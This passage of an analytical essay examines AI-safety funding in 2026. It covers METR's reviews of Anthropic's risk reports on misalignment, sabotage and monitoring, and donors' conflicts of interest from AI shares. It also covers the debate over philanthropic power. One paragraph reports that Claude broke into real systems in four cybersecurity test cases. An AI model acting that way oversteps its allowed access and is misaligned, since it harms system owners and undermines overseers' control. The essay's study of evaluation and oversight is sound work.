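The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism also gets money directly from Coefficient Giving, as one of its employees has disclosed. Bass says Tarbell places alarming articles in newspapers and magazines. Editors at those outlets can turn an article down, but a donor that pays reporters to cover AI affects how much coverage it gets. Tarbell's publication, Transformer, has criticised the safety side's super PACs for hiding their donors and the safety movement for its insularity. A publicity arm would be unlikely to publish such criticism.

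| Link | Type | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from Anthropic to METR | Absent | METR's funding policy |
| Free model usage from labs to METR | Direct | METR's own disclosure |
| Early Anthropic investor's money to METR | Indirect | Grants recommended by Tallinn's fund |
| Coefficient Giving's money to METR | None disclosed, possible through pooled funds | METR's list of donors |
| Coefficient Giving's money to Redwood | Direct | $36.6 million in November 2025 |
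| Coefficient Giving's money to Tarbell | Direct | An employee's disclosure |
| Anthropic shares to Coefficient Giving's budget | Indirect and unconfirmed | Transfer to an unnamed nonprofit |

Bass's description of METR as being "on Anthropic's payroll" is therefore false. His broader worry is reasonable for Redwood and Tarbell, but only if they believe that their funder wants them to protect Anthropic. Moskovitz gave grantees reason to doubt this when he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

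TNW makes a better criticism, which holds even if everyone is honest. Money for checking AI companies increasingly comes from fortunes made in AI companies, and donations from Anthropic staff may soon add to it. If AI shares crash, funding for scrutiny will shrink just when companies have the strongest reason to cut corners.

*The Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded, made a similar accusation against advocates. In July more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) traces the two nonprofits that helped to organise the letter, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, to effective altruism. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, and Encode has received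 money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Wang concludes that the effort was premeditated. The ties are real and help to explain how the organisers could produce a letter within a week of OpenAI's disclosure. But the letter named both nonprofits, and a shared donor cannot explain why 1,300 people at competing companies signed it.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Several of METR's reviews of Anthropic's work were critical, which is evidence against the claim that METR protects the company. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, with access to an unredacted copy. Anthropic then prepared a revised version, which METR also reviewed. In May METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI automating AI research. Anthropic again planned changes, which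 suggests that METR has some influence over the company.

The harshest review came in October and covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic had argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that the misbehaviour it knew about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have escaped notice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples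 that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR published this on 20 October, six days before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests that METR was not trying to protect Anthropic's share price.

Two more reports followed on 5 November, between the filing and the first day of trading. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that the August report had understated this acceleration. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models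 had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

The November findings are weaker evidence of independence than they first appear. A safety-minded company is embarrassed to have understated how fast it is moving, but an investor may be delighted to learn that its models are improving twice as fast as before. October's review contained nothing similar to please investors, so it is the better test of independence.

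These reviews count against the claim that METR protects Anthropic, but Bass can fit them into his theory. He thinks the network both flatters Anthropic and spreads alarm about AI, so he can treat a mild review as protection and a severe one as propaganda. Because his theory fits any possible review, readers can't use it to decide which reviews to trust.

Other safety advocates besides METR also criticise Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with a relatively strong safety culture but considers that culture inadequate. He thinks a bill the company drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Such criticism is hard to reconcile with the "ideological monoculture" that Bass describes.

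### Access, redaction and the choice of subject

METR depends more on the labs' permission than on any one donor. Other donors can at least partly replace a foundation that stops giving, but only Anthropic can let METR examine its internal workings. Years ago, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* listed the companies' willingness to give access among the things that would determine whether METR became an auditor.

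The terms have improved quickly. Jurkovic and colleagues did what they called a "relatively lightweight" review, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it didn't do so or redact anything. On 15 October Anthropic announced a different arrangement that gives six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

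But Anthropic can still redact confidential facts, and in November it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for anyone who fears a race, but it also suits a company with trade secrets to protect. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but still have to trust METR's account of what it showed.

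Earlier redactions had mattered less. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it withheld details of a checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. None of this affected its conclusions, according to Sato, a METR employee. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The assessment for which METR had the most access to a lab is therefore also the one that outsiders can check least. Greater access may often make assessments harder to check, because the evidence that reveals most about a lab's progress is also what its rivals would most like to see.

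An evaluator's choice of subject is even harder to judge from published reviews. METR studies whether developers might lose control of their AI. Its donors mostly share that concern, and so do many people at Anthropic. An evaluator can be honest about loss of control and never examine how a company treats copyrighted work or how its products affect employment. Anyone who considers those the real dangers will learn little from METR, however independent it is.

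Outside scrutiny can be useful even before the outsiders have read anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in there. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This benefit came from preparing transcripts for someone else to examine, and didn't depend on METR's independence.

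### Bank supervisors and accountants

In his September essay, Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The October terms address only part of this objection. METR can now publish conclusions that Anthropic dislikes, and removing METR would hurt Anthropic's reputation, but Anthropic could still do it, whereas a bank has no power to remove its supervisor.

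Gyges also objected to METR's social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from the labs. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic, because accountants generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated. A desk inside Anthropic will create more friendships of this kind, which will make it harder for METR's staff to write that Anthropic's monitoring is weak.

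Accountants are a mixed model, because the companies they audit pay them. Arthur Andersen collected $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000, and another $27 million for consulting there. After Enron's fraud came out, Congress let companies keep paying their auditors but barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors and created a public board to inspect accounting firms.

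METR is therefore stricter about money than an ordinary auditor, and stricter than some of its peers. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and builds benchmarks, lists paid work for Anthropic in 2024 and for xAI and METR in 2025, so readers can allow for those relationships. METR's policy makes hiring harder, because the labs would pay the people it needs far more. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, writing on a forum as elizabethbarnes, describes having to compete directly with the labs for staff.

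METR lacks the legal standing of an accountant. A listed company cannot publish its yearly accounts without an audit, but Anthropic could publish its next risk report without METR. SB 53 left out the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

### Remedies

Having many donors protects an evaluator from any one of them, but only if the donors' interests differ. In *Why donate?*, METR calls its wide range of supporters a safeguard, and it refuses gifts from frontier-lab employees. If most new philanthropy comes from AI shares, though, even a large group of donors will want much the same thing and lose money at the same time. A compulsory fee on every frontier lab, paid to a body that assigns the evaluators, would be a steadier source of funding. The companies would pay for their reviews, as they pay accountants, but could not choose a friendlier reviewer.

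Public money has other weaknesses. Berger argues that philanthropy has to act first because governments are slow, and that state safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. He also said regulators might later hire the experts whom philanthropy had trained. That is sensible planning, but it is also what Bass fears. An American evaluator that relied on federal grants would now depend on an administration whose president calls the danger a hoax. Britain's institute and the EU's AI Office already pay METR, and combining their money with private gifts makes METR less dependent on either source.

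Recusal is easier, and it is routine in other fields. Britain's Medical Research Council, according to its *Conflicts of interest*, does not assign a grant application to a panel member with an identified conflict. METR could likewise keep anyone with close friends at Anthropic off its Anthropic reviews. But few people can judge a frontier lab's safety case, and most of them know each other, so a rule as strict as the accountants' might exclude the best reviewers. A milder rule would let them take part but have someone without such ties sign off on the conclusions.

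Moskovitz and Tuna's nonprofit could also sell its Anthropic shares as soon as any restrictions on early investors allow. Selling would not slow Anthropic, because someone else would own the shares, and it might reduce the nonprofit's future grants by billions of dollars. But Coefficient Giving's grantees would no longer have to explain why their budgets rise with the value of a company they criticise or evaluate. Until then, Levine could name the nonprofit at no cost.

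## 2026: New AI fortunes and the dispute over philanthropic power

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, the largest donors in the history of AI safety, made their fortune at Facebook. The next large donors will mostly be people who got rich from AI. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, each of its seven founders owned stock worth about $20 billion, and many of its 5,300 employees were about to become millionaires. Some of them had thought about giving money away long before they were rich. KQED recounts that Dario Amodei and another founder, Jared Kaplan, bonded as doctoral students when they spent a car journey discussing which charities could do the most good.

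People who own AI shares and pay for AI safety have a conflict of interest, and the new donors may have far more money than the old ones. Their wealth has revived a century-old argument about philanthropic power. In 1910 Congress refused to give John D. Rockefeller a charter for his foundation, and a federal commission soon recommended regulating or closing it, according to The Nation's *The Future of Philanthropy*. Hall (2013), in *Philanthropy, the Nonprofit Sector & the Democratic Dilemma*, describes this as a conflict between "voice" and "equality". Citizens are free to support whatever causes they like, but if some have vastly more to spend, a rich minority can sometimes override what most people want.

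### Who has promised what

Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which comes to $112 billion at the listing price. Amodei said in January that staff had also pledged shares worth billions (quoted in Stock, 2026, *Effective Altruism's big payday*). The company encourages such pledges by matching employees' gifts of shares with non-voting stock. Stock also reports that a former employee remembered an interviewer asking whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He said yes without knowing whether the job depended on it, and resigned before he received any shares. A promise made in a job interview is less voluntary than it sounds, though one man's memory doesn't establish a hiring policy.

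Most of this money can't be spent yet, because many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. *Reflections on "third wave" philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* points out that nobody knows whether people will honour pledges they made before the listing. *A tech podcast inspired AI workers to donate $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that Peter Thiel has encouraged about a dozen signers of the Giving Pledge, an earlier public promise by billionaires, to withdraw from it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects AI donors to feel more urgency.

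Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits the company itself to putting 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the listing price were the baseline, a 50% rise would allow the board to increase the fund to 7% of a $2.25 trillion company, or about $158 billion, more than double its initial value. Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund would therefore have a strong reason to want Anthropic to grow.

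Anthropic says the fund might make large gifts to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It also says the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving. Stockholders still have to approve the plan, but the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and could probably approve it by themselves. Critics quoted in *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (Gamboa, 2026) regard such pledges as an attempt to buy goodwill while the public worries about AI.

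The largest single pool of money belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26% of OpenAI. Unlike the Anthropic donors' money, it already belongs to a charity. In March 2026 the Foundation announced $1 billion in grants over the following year for health research, resilience against AI's dangers, help for displaced workers and children's mental health (Klein 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*). That would make it about as large a grantmaker as Coefficient Giving was in 2025, but $1 billion is less than 0.5% of the value of its OpenAI shares.

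### Ransohoff's estimate, before and after the listing

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods work at the payments company Stripe, tried to add these sums up in May 2026. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, counted three pools:

- OpenAI Foundation: $850 billion × 26% ≈ $220 billion
- Anthropic's founders: $900 billion × 13% × 80% ≈ $90 billion
- Anthropic's staff, including the company's matching gifts: about $60 billion

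The total is $370 billion. She assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. She considered that conservative, because American foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds pay out 20% to 25%. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend the recipients later. If share prices doubled and the donors spent 15%, annual spending would be about $100 billion.

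Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, thinks the rate could be far lower. He said in July that during earlier waves of new fortunes, even wealthy people tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. The law requires private foundations to pay out 5%, which is between his figure and Ransohoff's.

Since Ransohoff made her estimates, Anthropic has listed and its value has risen from the $900 billion she used to $1.5 trillion. The founders turned out to own closer to 10% of the company than 13%, so the value of their pledge rose by less than the share price. The updated column below raises her staff estimate in line with the share price, adds the company's proposed fund and leaves OpenAI's valuation unchanged.

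| | May 2026, in billions of dollars | After the listing, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 220 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 112 |
| Anthropic's staff | 60 | 100 |
| Anthropic's company fund | Not yet announced | 75 |
| **Total** | **370** | **507** |
| Yearly giving at 10% | 37 | 51 |
| Yearly giving at 5% | 18.5 | 25 |
| Yearly giving at 1% to 1.5% | 3.7 to 5.6 | 5.1 to 7.6 |

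EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that all the pledges and the fund together would commit about 20% of its shares, which is $300 billion at the listing price. The three Anthropic rows add up to roughly the same amount, $287 billion.

Every figure in the table moves in proportion to share prices. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, the total would drop to about $364 billion, close to Ransohoff's original sum. If OpenAI's shares also fell by half, the total would be about $254 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy valued the OpenAI Foundation at $130 billion in a headline, and by May the Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth $90 billion more without any action on its part.

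Even so, the payout rate matters more than the price. Doubling Ransohoff's $370 billion and applying Reich's 1.5% gives $11 billion a year, well below what a 5% payout would yield at the original prices. Reich's rate describes how much rich people give away, so it is a fair warning about the founders and staff, but it fits the OpenAI Foundation less well because the Foundation has no other use for its money. At 5% from the Foundation and 1% to 1.5% from Anthropic's people, yearly giving would be about $13 billion to $14 billion, before counting the company fund. The 5% isn't guaranteed, because that minimum applies to private foundations and the Foundation is still legally a public charity. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects it to become a private foundation eventually.

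Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) is sceptical of the whole prediction, because similar excitement surrounded the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and the donations of MacKenzie Scott. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even $51 billion a year would add only about 8%.

Even a small part of this money would be a large sum for AI safety. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts roughly $840 million in Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants in a public database, of which about $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI. If the new donors gave at Reich's low rate and a tenth of their donations went to AI safety, the field would receive between $510 million and $760 million a year from them, more than Coefficient Giving, its largest donor, gave in 2025.

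Jacobin, a socialist magazine, objects that such grants mostly circulate among effective altruists, through conferences, fellowships and think tanks. This objection has some force, since many grants do pay the salaries of people in the movement. Jacobin also argues that a field containing a $1.5 trillion company can no longer be called neglected. But Anthropic's value reflects the profits that investors expect from selling AI, and little of it is available to anyone who wants to check or restrain the company.

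Very few people would choose the recipients. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI-safety grants, and that they will soon direct more than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion, that would average $17 million to $33 million each. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) predicts that the new donors will turn to a few organisations such as Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, which will become "very powerful, very quickly". Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient Giving's advice, partly because the OpenAI Foundation makes its own decisions. But the two organisations have interests in common, and the Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its health grants.

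### Reich and Berger on the right to give

Reich and Berger debated these questions in San Francisco on 9 July 2026, before an audience of founders, lab employees and philanthropy professionals. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* records the conversation. They had been arguing about these questions for some 15 years. Reich sat on GiveWell's board when Open Philanthropy became independent.

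Reich defined big philanthropy as "the direction of private assets toward public influence". He said this makes it a form of power, which people in a democracy should examine before they thank anyone for it. He did not want to abolish big philanthropy, because foundations can usefully pay for experiments that take decades, while politicians focus on the next election and companies on the next quarter. But if an experiment works, he said, the donor should present it humbly to the public and let a legislature decide whether to adopt it, a process he called an audition for legitimacy.

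Berger started from personal ethics. As a student he had met the philosopher Peter Singer and wondered what he owed to other people, and he then helped small donors at GiveWell choose charities. Those donors were acting on their own idea of a good world, and he saw a billionaire's foundation as doing the same on a larger scale. He thought that requiring donors to justify every gift to the public would leave too little room for individual freedom.

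He also argued that democracy overlooks some people and animals that donors can help. The children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine don't vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Animals on factory farms have no vote anywhere. People who would move to a city if it built more homes can't vote in that city's elections. Coefficient Giving has been the largest funder of campaigns to build more homes. In September he told Smith that philanthropy is right to take up causes that have a strong ethical case but would not win a majority.

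Reich accepted that people want to express their moral views, but asked why that should entitle them to tax breaks, legal protection for donors, foundations that last forever and very little accountability. He imagined Bill Gates watching a documentary about a school curriculum while on an exercise bike and deciding to try it in the United States. Reich also has ideas about schools when he exercises, but he doesn't have Gates's money to try them out. Once Gates acts on his idea, children he has never met will study the new curriculum, so the gift affects them and their parents as well as expressing his views.

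Berger conceded that the tax rules for charitable giving favour the rich. A donor can give away shares that have risen in value without paying tax on the gain, and the deduction is worth most to people in the highest tax bracket, while many ordinary givers get nothing. He thought these rules did more for the rich than donor-advised funds, which Reich had called a scandal because they have no minimum yearly payout. Berger cited an average payout from the funds of around 20% a year, but Reich replied that nobody publishes figures for individual accounts, so many could be paying out nothing despite that average.

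Reich conceded that his argument applied less well to global poverty. His theory is about citizens of one democracy, and there is no world government to which a donor could submit a malaria programme. He still regarded foreign charity as a second-best remedy, because lasting improvements need a working state in the country concerned. He objected most strongly to donors who try to change policy at home, where he thought the danger of rule by the rich was greatest.

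Reich then advised new donors to consider giving their money to intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving if they wanted to be effective, spend it within their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff. That would get money out of idle accounts, but also give Coefficient Giving's 180 employees more of the power he wanted people to examine.

### Two further objections to generosity

Two other political theorists have criticised philanthropy on grounds that would apply even if Berger's staff never made a mistake. Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that donors can treat people paternalistically by substituting their own judgement in matters that are properly those people's to decide, even if the result is good. The harm lies in the relationship, because people who depend on a gift must defer to someone who doesn't have to listen to them.

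This objection mostly doesn't apply to cash transfers, because the recipients choose what to buy, but it applies more to grants for AI safety. A donor who decides that the public should worry more about extinction than about unemployment, and funds research, journalism and career advice on that basis, has made a judgement that other people might have wanted to make for themselves. People can still ignore the journalism, but the objection becomes more serious when the donor's preferred definition of danger ends up in a company's safety rules or a statute.

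In *The Tyranny of Generosity* (2022), Theodore Lechterman worries that donors displace public decisions. He argues that citizens should settle certain questions together, such as what justice requires and who should provide essential services. If a donor settles one first, the public loses its part in the decision, even if it would have chosen the same thing. This describes the AI safety community's early history rather well. Private donors paid for safety research, helped to fund labs and took a board seat before any legislature had seriously discussed whether companies should build AGI. The defence is that governments were not interested, and a donor can hardly displace a decision nobody was trying to make. That defence was good in 2015 but is much weaker now that legislators are writing laws on the subject.

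### From malaria vaccines to laws on AI

Berger's defence works best for malaria vaccines, where a donor pays for the research but health officials are free to reject the result and parents are free to refuse it for their children. The defence is weaker for his other examples, because a law on farm-animal welfare binds farmers and a change in housing rules binds the neighbours. He was already defending donors' influence over rules as well as their gifts.

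AI laws bind every company that meets their definitions and affect everyone who uses those companies' products, but some of the people with most at stake have no say in them. Foreigners, children and future generations cannot vote in California, though they could all suffer from a disaster that began in a lab there. Berger's argument gives donors a reason to speak for them.

Berger's argument also supports donors on the other side. A patient in a poor country who might be cured by a drug that AI helps to discover has no vote in California either, and could reasonably want AI to go faster. A wealthy accelerationist could claim to represent that patient as sincerely as Moskovitz claims to represent future generations, though neither donor has consulted the people they claim to represent. The argument can show that a group deserves an advocate, but not which advocate has understood the group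 correctly.

Worry about AI is also no longer a minority view. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so safety donors have less need to argue that they represent a minority whom voters ignore. They could instead say that they balance the companies' lobbying. That would justify spending enough to be heard, but the argument is harder to make after an election in which the safety side outspent its opponents.

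Reich's test gives different results for different kinds of influence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do fairly well on it, because elected legislators debated and approved them and can repeal them. Biden's executive order on AI does less well. An elected president signed it and another revoked it, but few voters could have known that a think tank with a grant from Open Philanthropy had helped to draft it. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board and Tallinn's investment in Anthropic were never put to a public decision.

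The test also assumes that the public can reject a failed experiment. It can reject a school curriculum, but if funding a careful lab speeds up the AI race, a legislature that disapproves ten years later cannot undo the advance. Someone funding that kind of experiment has a stronger duty to seek consent beforehand, even though it is hardest to get people's attention then.

### Can people with AI shares oppose AI companies?

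On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams argued in *AI Frontiers* that effective altruism had become too close to AI companies to stop them. He also thought the movement was too open to handing the future to AI, and wanted humanists to lead the opposition. The second complaint matters because people who think AI minds could have good lives may see less reason to insist that humans stay in charge. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made a similar accusation in the same magazine against utilitarians at AI companies.

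Williams's first complaint could be right even if no one is corrupt. A ban on superintelligence would probably destroy much of Anthropic's value, and with it much of the founders' $112 billion pledge. Grantmakers who hope to advise those founders, and researchers who may want jobs at the company, therefore have a reason to prefer evaluations and transparency laws, which the company can accept. They can sincerely believe that a ban is impractical, and even they will find it hard to tell how much their circumstances contributed to that belief.

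In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published a month earlier, Scott Alexander (2026) answers a related accusation, that AI companies invented the fear of AI to raise their share prices or win favourable regulation. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. He also found that Amodei was discussing the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

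This is convincing evidence that the fear is sincere and did not come from the companies. It answers Williams less fully, because his complaint is about what frightened people will do once they own shares. Kokotajlo and Coxon acted against their financial interests, but they had to leave their companies to do it, and most of their colleagues stayed.

The best reply to Williams is that people close to Anthropic do oppose it in ways that could harm it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, and the institute he helped to found later asked for a pause that Anthropic declined to support. METR published its harshest review of the company days before Anthropic filed to sell shares. Ten days after Williams's essay, CA23 used the community's main forum to accuse Anthropic of racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control and planning to use its lead for safety research.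 CA23 expected that lead to last less than a month. Mowshowitz had already written at length against Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal AI law.

These examples show that the movement can criticise Anthropic, but not yet that its institutions will fund a serious attempt to stop the company. People risk little by writing forum posts, and Tallinn made his fortune before he invested in AI. Better evidence will come after spring 2027, when the staff can sell their shares. If some of the new donors fund campaigns that would lower the value of their remaining stock, Williams will have been too pessimistic. He will look right if nearly all the money goes to technical research and moderate regulation, though donors could still have good reasons for that choice.

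### Safeguards for funders

Several safeguards could make the new donors' power easier to accept. Funders already use some of them, mostly in partial form.

| Safeguard | What it would change | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People could see who pays for what | Partial: many grants are public, but some holdings and donors are not |
| Independent boards | Someone without shares in the company could refuse a grant or a sale | Rare among the new AI funds |
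| Spend-down dates | A fund's power would end at a known time | A general aim of many donors, but seldom a binding date |
| Several donors | A grantee could survive losing one of them | Growing, though many would hold the same shares |
| Citizen panels | People outside the movement would help choose grants | No large AI-safety funder is known to use one |
| Funding of critics | Someone would have the time and money to find mistakes | Occasional |

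Disclosure is the easiest measure to adopt and has the biggest gaps. Moskovitz and Tuna have still not named the nonprofit that holds their Anthropic shares. EconoTimes reported in October that Anthropic had not said who would oversee its new fund or who would receive the money. Anthropic set the fund up as a wholly owned limited liability company so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Such a company doesn't have to publish the yearly return that American charities file, but the fund's structure wouldn't prevent Anthropic from promising to publish an equivalent list of grants.

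An independent board would do more than disclosure, which only lets outsiders see decisions after they are made. California set a precedent in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became ordinary companies. The state made them preserve their charitable assets, which went to new foundations with separate boards. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge* reports critics' concern that OpenAI's restructuring abandoned this model and left its Foundation tightly bound to the company. The Foundation's defenders can answer that it needs close ties to supervise OpenAI's safety work. That is a good reason for some of its directors to sit on the company's board, but not for nearly all of them to also decide which outside groups get grants, including groups that might criticise OpenAI.

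Spend-down dates limit how long a donor's power lasts, but they can increase it in the meantime. The Gates Foundation plans to close by 2045, while Anthropic's founders have announced how much they will give but no comparable deadline. Reich pointed out that people who expect AGI within ten years have reason to spend almost everything before then, since money may matter less afterwards. If they are right about the timing, spending fast is sensible, but it would also concentrate their influence in the years when society makes its most important decisions about AI and leave others little time to notice mistakes.

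Having several donors helps only if they would make different funding decisions. The OpenAI Foundation and the Anthropic donors come from rival companies, which should help a critic of either company. A critic of both could find it equally hard to get funding from either source.

Citizen panels come closest to what Reich, Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman want, because they give some of the decision to people the donor did not choose. They are also practical on a modest scale. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let a panel of 50 people, selected to represent the population, distribute €25 million of her inheritance. Moskovitz gave up on letting effective altruists vote on grants because he could not decide who counted as one, but a random draw from the whole population avoids that problem. Ordinary people might judge technical research badly, so a sensible version would leave that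 to specialists. A panel could decide how to divide money among work on extinction, unemployment and other harms, and review any grant meant to change the law.

Funding critics is harder to do well, since a critic who depends on the donor may hold back. Long grants that the donor cannot withdraw would help. Some grantees already present opponents' arguments. *Asterisk*, which receives money from Coefficient Giving, published an account of the July debate, in which Reich had a full evening to argue that the kind of power Coefficient Giving holds needs more scrutiny. The magazine disclosed the funding beneath the account.
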